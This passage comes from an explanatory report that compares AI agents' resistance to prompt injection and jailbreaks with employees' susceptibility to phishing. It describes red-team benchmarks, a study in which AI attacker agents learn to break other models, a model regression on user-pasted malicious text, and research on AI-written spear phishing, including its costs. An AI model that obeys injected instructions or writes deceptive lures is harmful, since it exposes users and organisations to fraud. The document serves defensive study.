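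These results come from different tests, so they don't show how much of the drop reflects a better model and how much reflects the change of test. In its system card for Opus 4.5, Anthropic identifies the earlier test as Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark. It later retired that benchmark because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases, so the scores no longer distinguished between them. The replacement has new scenarios, some of which require the agent to operate a computer through its screen, and it counts success after at most 15 attempts.

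Models can be compared fairly only on the same test. On the newer test, Anthropic found that Opus 5 also improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.8, when attackers had a single attempt, with 0.2% of attacks succeeding instead of 0.5%. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 16.5% of the time against Muse Spark, the best-performing model from another company, and 20.0% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic tested the Claude models without extra safeguards and its competitors' models as publicly available, so outside filters on Claude cannot explain the gap.

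Even the newer test reuses existing attacks. Participants in a red-teaming competition wrote them against various leading models, and the organizers kept 1,130 that tended to work on more than one. Nobody adjusted them after seeing how Opus 5 responded. Given the results of Nasr and colleagues, the 2.0% figure is better read as evidence of resistance to attacks already in circulation than of resistance to someone studying Opus 5 in particular.

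If every attempt against Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the formula for repeated tries given earlier implies that an attacker with a hundred attempts would succeed more than 99% of the time. The actual figure was 63%, apparently because the model resisted almost every attempt in some scenarios and gave way easily in others. The single-attempt rate therefore understates the risk from a patient attacker, but by less than the formula implies.

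### Results with the outer layers switched on

To better estimate how a determined attacker would do, Anthropic used a Gray Swan tool called Shade, which improves its attacks through practice. In the coding test, Shade had practiced on the same scenarios against earlier models. Its attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded in 7.03% of attempts with extended thinking and 17.44% without it. For Opus 5, the figures were 0.56% and 0.41%. Turning on the probes lowered the rate for Opus 5 to 0.18% and the number of breached scenarios from 13 to 4 with extended thinking. In a smaller test of computer use, attacks on Opus 5 with extended thinking succeeded in one of 14 scenarios, compared with seven for Opus 4.8.

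Anthropic tested its models' web browsing in 129 simulated environments containing attacks by professional red-teamers, with ten attempts allowed in each. Without safeguards, and with extended thinking, attacks succeeded against Opus 5 in 11 environments and against Opus 4.8 in 81. With auto mode turned on, they succeeded against Opus 5 in none and against Opus 4.8 in one. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* also notes that OpenAI had said the previous December that the problem might never be fully solved.

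Much of the protection comes from the outer layers. Attacks on Claude Mythos 5, a more capable model than Opus 5 in several areas, succeeded in 71 of the 129 environments when it had no safeguards and in none when it ran with auto mode. Capability evidently does not make a model resistant, and a company can protect against a weakness from outside while it works on the model. The company can probably also replace a classifier sooner than it can retrain a large model.

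Zero successful attacks in 129 environments does not rule out a real weakness. If the environments were a random sample of what agents encounter on the web, the true share of vulnerable ones could be as high as about 2.3% and there would still be a 5% chance of seeing no successful attacks (0.977^129 ≈ 0.05). Ten attempts per environment is also far fewer than the 200 in the coding test, and attackers who spent longer had already broken twelve defenses with near-zero published attack success rates.

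In other respects, the tests are harder on agents than real attacks are. Anthropic points out that real attackers do not usually know exactly what task the agent is doing or what else it has read, and that each failed attempt risks exposing them. The tests are therefore a reasonable way to look for weaknesses but a poor estimate of how often agents fail in ordinary use.

### Google DeepMind's swarm of attackers

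In November 2026, Kurakin and colleagues reported tests in which capable AI agents worked together as the attacker. There were eight teams of two agents, and each agent could test 20 candidate texts per scenario, for a total of 320 queries. The agents shared notes and could see which candidates had come closest. They also began with a library of strategies that had worked in practice runs against an older Gemini model.

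The team tested seven models on 100 scenarios like the tutoring example. In the table, a model resists a scenario if none of the attacker's texts succeed within the given number of queries. Gemini 3.6 Flash was the weakest attacker in the Gemini family, and Gemini 4 Argon was the strongest attacker overall.

| Defending model | Resisted Gemini 3.6 Flash, 150 queries | Resisted Gemini 4 Argon, 150 queries | Resisted Gemini 4 Argon, 320 queries |
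|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 9% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 8% | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 6% | 1% | 1% |

Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attack by three weaker Gemini models within 150 queries. When Argon itself was the attacker, it succeeded in 13 scenarios within the same limit and in 34 with its full budget. A developer who had tested Argon for 150 queries using only older, weaker models would have found no successful attacks.

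The three models at the bottom of the table have open weights, so anyone can download and run them. They failed in 99 of 100 scenarios, although they do well on standard tests of ability.

Later queries against Gemini 4 Argon succeeded more often than earlier ones. After 150 queries, 87 scenarios were still intact. If the chance of success per query had stayed the same, about 74 would have been intact after 320 queries, but only 66 were. The attacking agents were probably learning from their failures, which an attacker with a fixed list of texts cannot do.

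The attacking models also learned from one scenario to the next. When Argon attacked Gemini 3.8 Flash with a frozen library of strategies, Gemini's resistance fell to 34% within 150 queries. When Argon started with an empty library but could add each success to it, resistance fell to 5%. The main results all used a frozen library, so they may understate what a real group of attackers could achieve by keeping records. Hiding a model's reasoning from the attacker helped somewhat: Argon resisted 100% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's attacks when Argon's reasoning was hidden, and 92% when Gemini could read it.

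The study has limited implications for products because the researchers switched off the filters that normally surround Gemini, used harmless goals and looked only at the agent's next action. In a side experiment, they left the filters on and used 80 AgentDojo scenarios with malicious goals. A weaker attacker, GLM-5.3, broke Gemini 3.6 Flash in only 6 of them within 25 queries. This suggests that the table describes something close to a worst case, but it does not show how much the filters contributed, because the goals and query budget also differed from the main test. The study also included no Claude or GPT models, so it does not show whether Gemini 4 Argon is more or less resistant than they are.

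The study does show that resistance depends on the attacker. The best attacker also scored far higher than the others on a separate test of exploiting software flaws. The researchers suspect that the two skills are related. If they are right, each new generation of models will weaken the defenses of the previous one. Developers have a head start because they can use a new system to attack their own models before releasing it. Kurakin and colleagues recommend that they do this and also rely on layers of defense outside the model.

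### Text that users paste in

Tests of this kind hide the attacker's text in something the agent fetches itself, but people also paste text into models. An employee might copy a job application or a supplier's email into a chat window and ask for a summary, and the model then receives any instructions in it as part of the employee's own message.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, reports that the model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection evaluation in the document, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes it as more resistant than Opus 5. But the card also says the model is more likely than earlier models to follow malicious instructions in text that a user pastes into a prompt. Digital Matters reports in *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026) that the card calls this a regression from both Opus 5 and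 Mythos 5.1, but it found no figure for the size of the regression.

One plausible explanation is that training has taught Opus 5.5 to distrust text from tools and trust the user, so it is most easily misled when an attacker's words come from the user. Ye and colleagues found that, inside one of OpenAI's open models, labels showing where text came from mattered surprisingly little compared with the style of the text. The label seems to matter a good deal for Opus 5.5, although nobody has published a test that presents the same passages both as tool text and as user text.

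The finding concerns an attack that combines manipulation of a person with an attack on a model. If a model does not follow an instruction placed on a web page, an attacker can try to get a person to deliver it instead, and the person need not do anything that feels risky. Security courses teach employees to be careful about links, attachments and payment requests, but copying a paragraph and asking for a summary looks like none of these. The damage depends on what the assistant can do. In a plain chat window, it might produce a dishonestly favorable summary of a job application, but with access to email and files it could do much more harm.

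Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5*, a guide for developers, lists the behavior among the model's known quirks and advises them to mark pasted text in user messages. An application could do this automatically by putting pasted text in a separate, labeled box, so employees would not have to remember to mark it. Without this feature, users have to rely on the model or be careful themselves.

The episode also shows that an update sent to all customers may not benefit all of them. Customers who moved from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 all gained protection on the web and lost some in the chat window on the same day. Anthropic has since been extending the gains against hidden commands to cheaper models. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes such an improvement in Claude Haiku 5.5, which is meant for quick, repetitive work.

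### Jailbreaks

Developers use similar layers against jailbreaks, where the user is the attacker, but have to watch for different things. In 2025 Anthropic researchers introduced constitutional classifiers, which screen both what the user asks and what the model answers. They train the classifiers on examples that a language model generates from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. To cover a new danger, the company can change the list, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers without changing the main model.

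The twelve defenses that Nasr and colleagues broke included some against jailbreaks. One of these, an automatically optimized instruction telling the model to resist harmful requests, failed against 98% of attacks by a trained attacker. Screening by separate classifiers has held up better in Anthropic's own recent tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak against Fable 5.1, the more heavily guarded version. The company reported the same for Opus 5.5 three weeks later, but neither finding rules out less severe jailbreaks.

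Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifiers block some harmless requests because Anthropic chose a wide safety margin. They raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's classifiers did at launch, but they are still triggered more easily than Opus 5's.

These classifiers offer limited protection to potential fraud victims. Fable 5.1's extra safeguards concentrate on fields such as biology and cybersecurity, where a single answer could contribute to a catastrophe. A classifier could not recognize a polite email about an unpaid invoice as dangerous, because honest businesses send almost identical ones, so a fraudster may not need a jailbreak to get one written.

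### Why attack success rates are not click rates

A click rate usually measures responses to one stock email per person, while an attack success rate often includes many adaptive tries. For example, 1.8% of San Diego hospital staff clicked on the weakest lure. The difference in method is especially large for Gemini 4 Argon, where attacks eventually succeeded in 34% of scenarios, because the attacker had 320 tries and learned from them.

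Adjusting for the number of tries changes the comparison drastically. An employee with an independent 1.8% chance of clicking on each of 150 emails would have a 93% chance of clicking at least once (1 − 0.982^150). Attacks on Argon succeeded in 13% of scenarios after the same number of queries. The earlier cautions about this formula apply here, and anyone who received 150 suspicious emails would probably become wary or call the security team.

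Experiments could not easily remove this difference, because people remember earlier attempts. A laboratory can return a model to exactly the same state before each attempt, so the first 149 texts have no effect on how it responds to the 150th. Memory makes people harder targets for anyone who needs many tries, but it also prevents researchers from measuring a person's resistance as precisely as a model's.

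The two rates also measure different kinds of failure. Clicking a link is often only the first step, and an employee who clicks may still notice that the login page looks wrong and type nothing. In the DeepMind test, an agent had to carry out the attacker's complete instruction, with essentially every detail correct. The share of employees who entered their password on the fake page would be a fairer comparison. Both tests did, however, measure the target without its outer protection, since the hospital let its fake emails through the mail filter and Google DeepMind switched off the filters around Gemini.

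A low attack success rate also has different consequences for models and people, because a phisher has no exact copy of an employee to practice on. Attackers can rehearse against a model in private, especially if they can download it, and then use only the text that worked. The success rate after hundreds of tries may therefore be more relevant than the rate for one, since the victim sees only the last try.

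## Field trials of security training

Researchers test whether training makes people harder to fool by sending fake phishing emails to thousands of employees, training some of them and comparing how often each group clicks. Employers usually train everyone and watch whether clicks fall, so they cannot tell whether a drop came from the training or from easier emails. Trials with an untrained group have mostly found small benefits or none, while studies without one often report large gains.

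### The San Diego trial

Ho and colleagues analyzed eight monthly simulated phishing campaigns that UC San Diego Health ran between January and October 2023. The medical center randomly assigned 19,789 employees to five groups. Four groups received embedded training, in which clicking the link in a fake email opened a lesson about phishing. For the fifth, the control group, the link opened an error page that didn't mention phishing.

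Each of the four training groups received a different lesson. Employees either read a page or answered questions about an example email, and the lesson either gave general advice or explained the email that had just fooled them. The medical center also varied the order in which employees received the ten emails, so that no group would look well trained just because its later emails were easier. The last column of the table is the unweighted average of the four training groups.

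| Subject of the fake email | Clicked, control group | Clicked, training groups |
|---|---|---|
| Suspended email account | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Problem with a login | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Enrollment for benefits | 9.0% | 6.8% |
| Shared document | 9.6% | 6.8% |
| Medical document on OneDrive | 9.9% | 9.1% |
| Document to sign | 11.1% | 10.0% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.6% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 18.3% |
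| Dress code | 30.0% | 27.1% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |

On average, employees in the training groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group, a reduction of about an eighth. When Ho and colleagues adjusted for the email, the month and each employee's earlier clicks, they found that training lowered the odds of a click (the chance of clicking divided by the chance of not clicking) by 9.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 5% to 14%, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the choice of email affected clicks far more than training did, and training made almost no difference to the email that drew the most clicks, which was about the vacation policy.

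If an attacker emails 20 people, the formula for repeated tries gives about a 94% chance of at least one click at a click rate of 13%, roughly the average in the trial, and 91% if training lowers the rate to 11.3%. The attacker could make up for the training by emailing three more people. By comparison, attacks already in circulation succeeded nearly two-thirds less often against Claude Opus 5 than against its predecessor.

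The benefit still has some value to a large employer. In an organization the size of UC San Diego Health, a 1.7-point reduction means about 340 fewer clicks each time a phishing email reaches everyone, and after each click the security team may have to reset a password or inspect someone's computer.

The lessons may also have helped the people who saw them by more than the 1.7-point average, since only 9,049 of the roughly 15,800 employees in the training groups saw one during the eight months. But an employer who buys embedded training still gets the average effect, and past behavior is a poor guide to who needs a lesson. The share of employees who had clicked at least once rose from 9.7% after the first month to 56% after the eighth, and hundreds of them avoided seven emails in a row before clicking on the last.

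### Lessons that few people read

Most employees who reached a lesson barely looked at it. More than half of all visits ended within 10 seconds. Depending on the type of lesson, between 37% and 51% of visits registered no time at all, although software that blocks scripts may account for a few of these. Employees formally completed only 24% of the lessons. Repetition does not seem to have tired them, since they completed 23% of first lessons and 24% of later ones. Ho and colleagues think people treat security as secondary to whatever they are trying to do.

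Among employees who received interactive lessons, those who had completed at least one had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later phishing email than those who had completed none. But employees chose whether to finish, and those patient enough to do so may already have been more careful readers of email. The lessons may therefore not have caused the difference.

Ho and colleagues argue that this cannot be the whole explanation. If careful people were simply more likely to finish lessons, employees who completed the reading pages should also have clicked less often than those who abandoned them, but they did not. The argument is reasonable but incomplete, because the interactive lessons took more effort. An employee could complete a reading page by scrolling down and pressing a button, but had to answer every question to complete an interactive lesson. Among lessons that gave general advice,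 employees completed 33% of the reading pages and only 16% of the interactive lessons. Finishing an interactive lesson may therefore have been a much better sign that someone was careful.

The gain would be modest even if the interactive lesson caused the entire difference and an employer could get everyone to complete one. The click rate would fall from 13% to about 11%, and an attacker with 20 recipients would still have about a 90% chance of getting at least one click.

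Each additional reading-page lesson that people completed was associated with 18.5% higher odds of clicking on later phishing emails. People had to click repeatedly to complete several lessons, so those who did so include many who are easy to fool. But Ho and colleagues adjusted for the number of earlier clicks and saw no similar increase with interactive lessons, so it is possible that the reading pages themselves did some harm.

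### Other trials of embedded training

An earlier and longer trial had already raised that possibility. Daniele Lain and colleagues (2022) sent eight fake emails over 15 months to about 14,000 employees of a large organization. Ho and colleagues report that employees who received embedded training clicked more often than those who received none. The training was a web page with several paragraphs of text and an optional exercise, much like the reading pages in San Diego.

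In a smaller trial in 2024, Lain and colleagues found that embedded training slightly reduced later clicks, but employees who got only an email warning them about the consequences of failing future tests did just as well. Making the lesson compulsory or rewarding people for it did not improve the results. Most of the benefit may therefore come from reminding people that phishing exists, which an employer can do with one short message.

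In a 2014 study, Deanna Caputo and colleagues found no significant difference in how often trained and untrained employees clicked over three rounds of fake emails. William Gordon and colleagues followed hospital staff who had to take an intensive course after clicking on at least five fake emails in two years. In the next five tests, these employees still clicked more often than other staff. This is limited evidence against training, because they had also clicked more often before the course and might have done even worse without it.

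### Separating the click from the person

Hydari and colleagues had no untrained group in their university data, so they estimated the effect of a click and the lesson that followed it statistically. Without correction for differences between employees, a click appeared to raise an employee's chance of clicking on the next email by 11.6 percentage points.

They made two corrections. One gives each record a weight based on the ratio

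P(click | job and campaign) / P(click | job, campaign and past behavior),

multiplied over the employee's campaigns so far. If someone's history already made a click likely, the ratio is below 1 and the click counts for less. The other correction adds measures of each employee's lasting tendency to click, such as whether they clicked on the first email they ever received. Both corrections together give the upper end of their range, 7.1 points, and the second alone gives the lower end, 1.4 points. On the lower figure, 85% to 90% of the apparent effect comes from lasting differences between people.

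A more familiar method, comparing each employee only with their own average, wrongly gives the opposite answer. It suggests that a click and its lesson reduce later clicking by 8.8 points, which an employer might present as proof that training works. But this method can show a drop even when employees learn nothing. Suppose an employee gets ten emails and clicks on exactly one of them at random. Their average click rate is 10%, but their rate on the email after the click has to be zero, because they have already made their only click.

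A click raised the chance of clicking on the next email by about 4 points if that email used none of the same persuasion techniques, such as urgency or an appeal to authority, and by about 11 points if it used exactly the same ones. Employees who spent at least 20 seconds on the lesson were slightly more likely to click again than those who closed it quickly. Hydari and colleagues suggest that people learn from a friendly page that clicking is harmless, although curious people might both click more and read more.

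Another reason for caution about their finding that marking the telltale signs in an email was associated with more repeat clicking is that all employees in a campaign saw the same page. This makes the page's effect hard to separate from that of the email that led to it. In San Diego, where the medical center assigned lessons at random, employees who saw the email with its warning signs in red clicked about as often on average as those who read general advice (12.0% and 12.2%).

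### Annual courses and forgetting

Many employers also require a yearly course. San Diego staff took one from the training company KnowBe4 that strongly emphasized social engineering. Ho and colleagues found no significant relationship between how long ago employees had finished the course and how often they clicked. Those who had taken it within the past month clicked about as often as those who were more than a year out of date.

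The data left out anyone whom the medical center had never assigned the course, so this comparison cannot rule out a permanent benefit, which would also make recent and long-ago graduates click equally often. Experiments on memory make a permanent benefit unlikely. In studies that Ho and colleagues reviewed, people scored better on security quizzes right after training, but the gain disappeared within four or five months, and in one study after a month. At that rate, a yearly course would leave employees without its benefit for most of the year.

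Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, randomly assigned employees of an American financial technology firm to lecture videos with a quiz, the same videos followed by interactive exercises, or a control group that got no training until after the trial. Within three months of the training, each of the 12,511 participants received one fake phishing email. The click rate was 10.6% with videos alone, 10.4% with videos and exercises, and 9.8% with no training. These differences could easily be due to chance.

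The control group had only 462 people, because the firm needed most of its staff to complete the course for legal compliance. With so few people, the 95% confidence interval for the effect of training runs from about 2 points fewer clicks to 3.5 points more. The trial therefore makes a large benefit very unlikely, but it is consistent with a benefit of 1.7 points, as in San Diego.

Training may also have worked differently on the hardest emails. Its effect was 9 to 10 points more favorable on hard emails than on easy ones. Rozema and Davis describe the overall pattern as not significant, although a pattern that strong would arise by chance only 1.4% of the time, below the usual 5% threshold. But if the mix of emails was the same in every group, only about 170 untrained employees received a hard one, so another trial would have to confirm the pattern before an employer could rely on it.

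### How hard the email is

Rozema and Davis rated their emails with the Phish Scale, which NIST developed so that employers can judge a click rate against the difficulty of the test. The scale combines the number of cues that could give the email away, such as spelling mistakes or a strange web address, with a rating of how well the message fits the recipient's work, called premise alignment. An email is harder to spot when it has fewer cues and fits the recipient's work more closely.

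Two members of the firm's security staff independently rated each of the 19 emails for difficulty, and a third helped settle disagreements. Employees clicked on 7.0% of the easy emails, 8.7% of the medium ones and 15.0% of the hard ones. A security manager who has promised to reduce clicks could therefore halve them by switching from hard emails to easy ones, even if employees learned nothing.

The ratings accounted for less than 1% of the variation in who clicked, partly because clicks are rare and depend heavily on the person and the moment. In San Diego, two emails about employee benefits seemed to fit the workplace equally well, but 7.6% of recipients clicked on one and 30.8% on the other. The scale may also become less useful as attackers use AI to write emails without the mistakes it counts.

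*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky et al., 2025) examined which emotional appeals make an email effective by comparing 31 fake emails with success rates from 0% to 36%. The most successful one told recipients that a colleague had mentioned them in Jira, a program for tracking work. Emails that asked for help or seemed to come from inside the company did somewhat better, while urgency and authority made no measurable difference, though all of these relationships were weak. Employees who learn to look for threats and deadlines may be watching for the wrong things, since a routine notification can fool more people than an alarming one.

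### Why some studies find large benefits

Tóth and colleagues also provide some of the most encouraging recent evidence for training. They followed more than 1,300 employees of 20 companies throughout 2024 and sent them over 13,000 fake emails. Anyone who clicked a link, opened an attachment or entered information had to complete a short lesson before going back to work. The share of emails that succeeded fell from 8.5% in January to an average of 4.2% from October to December.

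The 20 companies are all subsidiaries of one European holding company and share an email system and training program, so they are closer to one large test than to 20 separate ones. More importantly, none of them had an untrained control group. The emails changed from month to month, and their success rates ranged from 0% to 36%, so a different mix of emails could explain much of the fall. The low point of 2.8% came in August, when many employees were on vacation and ignored their email.

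Tóth and colleagues also report that about 70% of employees who fell for one email never did so again, and credit the immediate feedback. Chance alone could produce that figure. If nobody learned anything and every employee had a 5.1% chance, the average for the year, of falling for each of ten emails, about 41% would fall for at least one and about 32% for exactly one. So 78% of those fooled at least once would not be fooled again, slightly more than the 70% observed.

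It is harder to dismiss their finding that new employees made up less than 10% of the workforce during hiring periods but were the victims of about 25% of the successful attacks. This fits the view that regular tests make people more careful. But new employees also don't yet know what their company's normal messages look like, which would make them easier to fool even if the tests taught people nothing.

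Training companies report still larger improvements. According to KnowBe4 (2026), the share of employees likely to engage with a phishing email falls by 79% after a year of the kind of training it sells. The company analyzed 42 million simulated emails sent to 14.8 million people. With a sample that large, the drop is almost certainly not due to chance, but we can't tell from it what would have happened without training. San Diego staff took KnowBe4's training each year, with no visible effect on their clicks.

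Some favorable evidence also comes from outside the industry. A study of 7,089 South Korean organizations, which Ho and colleagues cite, found fewer security incidents where employees spent more time on training. Organizations that invest in training probably also invest in better filters and larger security teams, so training may account for only part of the difference.

Prümmer, van Steen and van den Berg (2024), in *Assessing the effect of cybersecurity training on end-users*, combined the results of 69 studies. They expressed each effect as *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread between individuals. Overall, training had an effect of *d* = 0.75, which researchers would usually call medium to large. The effect was 1.02 on knowledge, attitudes and other things that might lead to safer behavior, but only 0.36 (95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.80) on behavior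 itself in studies that compared separate groups of people.

That interval includes both zero and a substantial benefit, so the pooled studies do not show that training leaves behavior unchanged. By a standard conversion to the scale used in the San Diego trial, an effect (*d*) of 0.36 would cut a 13% click rate to about 7%, and an effect of 0.75 would cut it to about 4%. The actual reduction in odds in San Diego corresponds to a *d* of about 0.06.

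Part of the gap comes from what researchers measure. According to the Leiden Security and Global Affairs Blog's *The way forward for cybersecurity training programs*, 48 of the studies measured outcomes such as knowledge and intentions, and 33 measured behavior, in some cases by asking participants what they did. People can learn the signs of phishing and sincerely intend to look for them, but fail to do so when they are busy. The pooled studies gave little guidance on how to close this gap, because differences between games, presentations and other training methods were not statistically significant.

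Much of the remaining gap between laboratory and field results probably arises because laboratory participants are volunteers. In one laboratory study that Ho and colleagues describe, participants spent 15 minutes on their training, while most employees in San Diego left theirs within seconds. An employer can make employees open a lesson but has much less control over whether they think about it.

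### Counting passwords and reports

*Phishing Research Challenges Conventional Security Awareness Testing* (Townsend, September 2026) describes an analysis of 2.47 million simulated phishing emails that recommended counting leaked passwords and reports as well as clicks. The analysis is from *The Phishing Behaviour Report 2026* (Pistachio, 2026). Pistachio sells phishing simulations, including the kind the company recommends, which adapt to each employee. The emails went to 1,288 organizations, but the findings come from the 648 with a complete year of records, which had 123,692 users, according to Pistachio's *A Year of Phishing Behaviour in SMB and Mid-Market Organisations*.

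Employers who run phishing tests need to count the employees who enter a password as well as those who click, because someone who clicks may still type nothing into the fake login page. That reason holds regardless of the data from the company Pistachio, in which 1.57% of users gave up their login details in their first test. Clicks matter too, because in some attacks opening the page is enough to load malicious software.

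Pistachio's evidence that its programs work is weaker. Clicks rose for the first six months and then fell by 27% by the twelfth, while leaked passwords fell by 41%. The company attributes the early rise to harder and more frequent tests. But Pogorelec (2026) explains in *Companies may be measuring phishing resilience the wrong way* that each stage of the analysis covers a somewhat different set of people and organizations. Users also received fewer tests on average at twelve months (2.8) than at six (3.5), so if the company counted people who clicked at least once, part of the fall would reflect fewer opportunities to click. There was no untrained group for comparison here either.

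The comparison between departments is more useful because their tests were similarly difficult. Over the year, 26% of design staff clicked at least once, compared with 41% of construction staff. Technical knowledge gave little protection, as 29% of IT staff and 30% of software developers clicked. An attacker can choose to target the weakest department, and a company's average click rate is a poor measure of how exposed that department is.

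### Reports as a shared alarm

In their 2022 trial, Lain and colleagues found that some employees reported malicious emails quickly. This suggests that staff could warn of phishing sent to many people at once, since a single report can lead the security team to delete an email from every inbox.

The defender may need only one report, so each additional recipient improves the defender's chances. At the financial technology firm, 9.6% of recipients reported the fake email, so a group of 20 would have about an 87% chance of producing at least one report. But 10.4% clicked, so the same group would have about an 89% chance of producing at least one click. The outcome then depends on whether the first report comes before the first click.

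Rozema and Davis compared the times of the first report and the first click for 17 emails that drew both. The report came first for nine of them, about as often as expected by chance, and in those cases it was typically about 30 minutes ahead. A security team that reads reports once or twice a day would lose that advantage, so the firm would need software that can pull back a suspicious email within minutes, probably before anyone has confirmed that it is malicious.

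If people click and report equally quickly, the chance that the first response is a report equals reports' share of all responses. At the university that Hydari and colleagues studied, employees reported 5.6% of emails and clicked on 12.5%, which gives a 31% chance of a warning before the first click. Pistachio's users made 1.8 reports for every click by the twelfth month, which gives a 64% chance. The tests were different, so we can't use these figures to judge which workforce was better, but they show that an employer could double its chance of an early warning by increasing reports, without reducing clicks.

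It is less clear that training increases reporting. At the financial technology firm, 9.7% of trained employees reported the email, compared with 8.9% of untrained ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. At the university, clicking on an email and receiving the lesson raised an employee's chance of reporting the next email by about 0.8 percentage points. Reporting there depended heavily on a small number of people. Employees who had reported one email reported the next 43% of the time, compared with 4% for everyone else, so a team without one of these people may not report an attack at all.

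More reporting also means more false alarms, and employees who get no answer may stop reporting. Pogorelec suggests a one-click button and a prompt reply, which make reporting easier but give the security team more to read.

A shared alarm works best when many people receive the same email. It does little for the only recipient of a message, such as a finance clerk who gets a forged request from the chief executive. It is also less effective when an attacker uses AI to write a different email for each employee, because the security team must work out which other messages belong to the same attack before removing them.

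## Experiments in which AI deceives or persuades people

Spear phishing means researching a person and writing a deceptive email just for them. Doing this by hand takes time, so attackers have mostly kept it for valuable targets. Researchers have tested whether AI can do this work, and whether it can win people's trust or change their opinions in a longer conversation.

### Personalized phishing for three cents

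Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, sent test emails to about 7,700 people at a university as part of its phishing awareness training. Their software searched the web using each person's email address, and a language model used the results to write that person's email. The click rate was 3.9% for generic emails, 10.0% for emails personalized by AI and 24.2% for emails personalized by people. Generic emails did about equally well whether a person or a language model had written them, so the gain came from the personal details rather than better prose.

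Each AI-personalized email cost about three cents, so at a click rate of 10.0%, an attacker would pay about 30 cents per click. The emails that people personalized got clicks 2.4 times as often, so they would be cheaper per click only if each cost less than about 7.3 cents. At the US minimum wage, that pays for 36 seconds of work, which is not enough time to research a stranger and write to them.

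When an attacker has few targets, such as the only three people in a company who can approve a payment, it is still worth having a person spend an hour personalizing each email. If responses are independent, the attacker needs to send 18 generic emails for an even chance of at least one click, compared with seven personalized by AI or three personalized by a person.

AI personalization matters most for people an attacker would not have spent an hour on. Czybik and colleagues cite an estimate by the security firm Barracuda Networks that spear phishing makes up 0.1% of phishing emails but is linked to 66% of data breaches. AI lets an attacker send spear phishing emails of middling quality to everyone in an organization. AI personalization raised the click rate by 6.1 percentage points, more than three times the reduction from embedded training in the San Diego hospital trial.

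At three cents a message, AI personalization is still too expensive for the cheapest kinds of spam. Personalizing all 350 million messages in the campaign that Herley described would have cost $10.5 million, far more than the campaign earned. AI personalization costs about 49 cents for each click it gains over a generic email, so it is profitable only when a click is worth more than that, as one that leads to a work password probably is.

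The method also depends on public information about its targets, which the researchers found for 3,310 people, fewer than half of the recipients. They recommend limiting the information that anyone can link to an email address. Removing only some of it may not help much, though, because people with a low to medium amount of public information clicked the most.

### Details that help and details that backfire

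More information about a target may not help an attacker, because it gives the AI model more chances to make mistakes. Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) studied this at Brigham Young University in *Engineered Persuasion*, with 180 working adults in the United States. Participants described their jobs, then judged eight phishing emails that GPT-4o had written for them. The least personal emails used only the name of the workplace. More personal emails added the participant's name and job title, then their responsibilities, and finally a coworker and a shared project.

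With each added level of personalization, the odds that a participant would choose to open the link rose 28%, so the odds roughly doubled from the least to the most personal emails (1.28³ ≈ 2.1). But participants became suspicious when a detail was wrong or vague, or when their workplace would not have used email for such a request.

The participants knew the emails were fake, so their answers indicate which details make a story believable, not how often people would click. Among participants who chose not to click, a smaller share reported the email and a larger share deleted it as the emails became more personal. If employees do the same at work, security teams that rely on staff reports will hear least about the most convincing attacks.

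People may also find AI-written attacks more natural than ordinary email. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), 70 participants rated emails without knowing that the study was about AI. Those who saw real spear phishing emails found them more suspicious than harmless ones, but those who saw AI-written spear phishing emails found them slightly less suspicious than harmless ones. In signal detection terms, the second group's *d*′ was probably a little below zero, so warning them to be more suspicious would have led them to reject more good messages than bad ones.

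### AI against human writers

Czybik and colleagues found that people wrote much better lures than AI, but smaller studies have found that AI did equally well. In *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues divided 101 participants into four groups. The click rate was 12% in the control group, 54% for emails by human experts, 54% for emails by AI and 56% for emails by AI with human help. The team first described the experiment in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), when AI matching experts was more surprising than it is now.

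If the groups were equal in size, each had about 25 people, and a click rate of 54% has a margin of error of nearly 20 points. So the experiment could easily have missed a gap like the 14 points that Czybik and colleagues found. But it does show that personalized emails can work very well on volunteers, whoever writes them.

The Brigham Young team had also compared phishing text messages written by AI and by people. In *Assessing AI-Generated vs. Human-Authored Spear Phishing SMS Attacks*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2024) gave 25 people 12 messages each, half by GPT-4 and half by students. Participants ranked the messages and marked the point above which they would intend to click. They put 28.0% of GPT-4's messages and 21.3% of the students' above that point. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 2.9 points in the students' favor to 16.3 points in GPT-4's, so the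 study doesn't establish which did better.

The study's data do not firmly establish that people are more likely to fall for AI-generated scams than for human-written ones, although KSL's *AI is making spear phishing scams more successful, BYU research finds* reported this after a journal published the study in August 2026. The human-written messages came from novice students who had about 15 minutes to write up to four messages. The evidence that a message's subject affects people's responses is stronger. Participants intended to click on 38% of messages about their job, compared with 19% about a hobby and 17% about something they had posted on social media.

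AI has probably improved since these tests, several of which used GPT-4 or GPT-4o. Hoxhunt, a company that sells phishing training, found that AI-written spear phishing was 31% less effective than its human experts' in 2023 and 24% more effective by March 2025, according to SecurityWeek. The company benefits from alarm about AI, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

### Older volunteers and a week of chat

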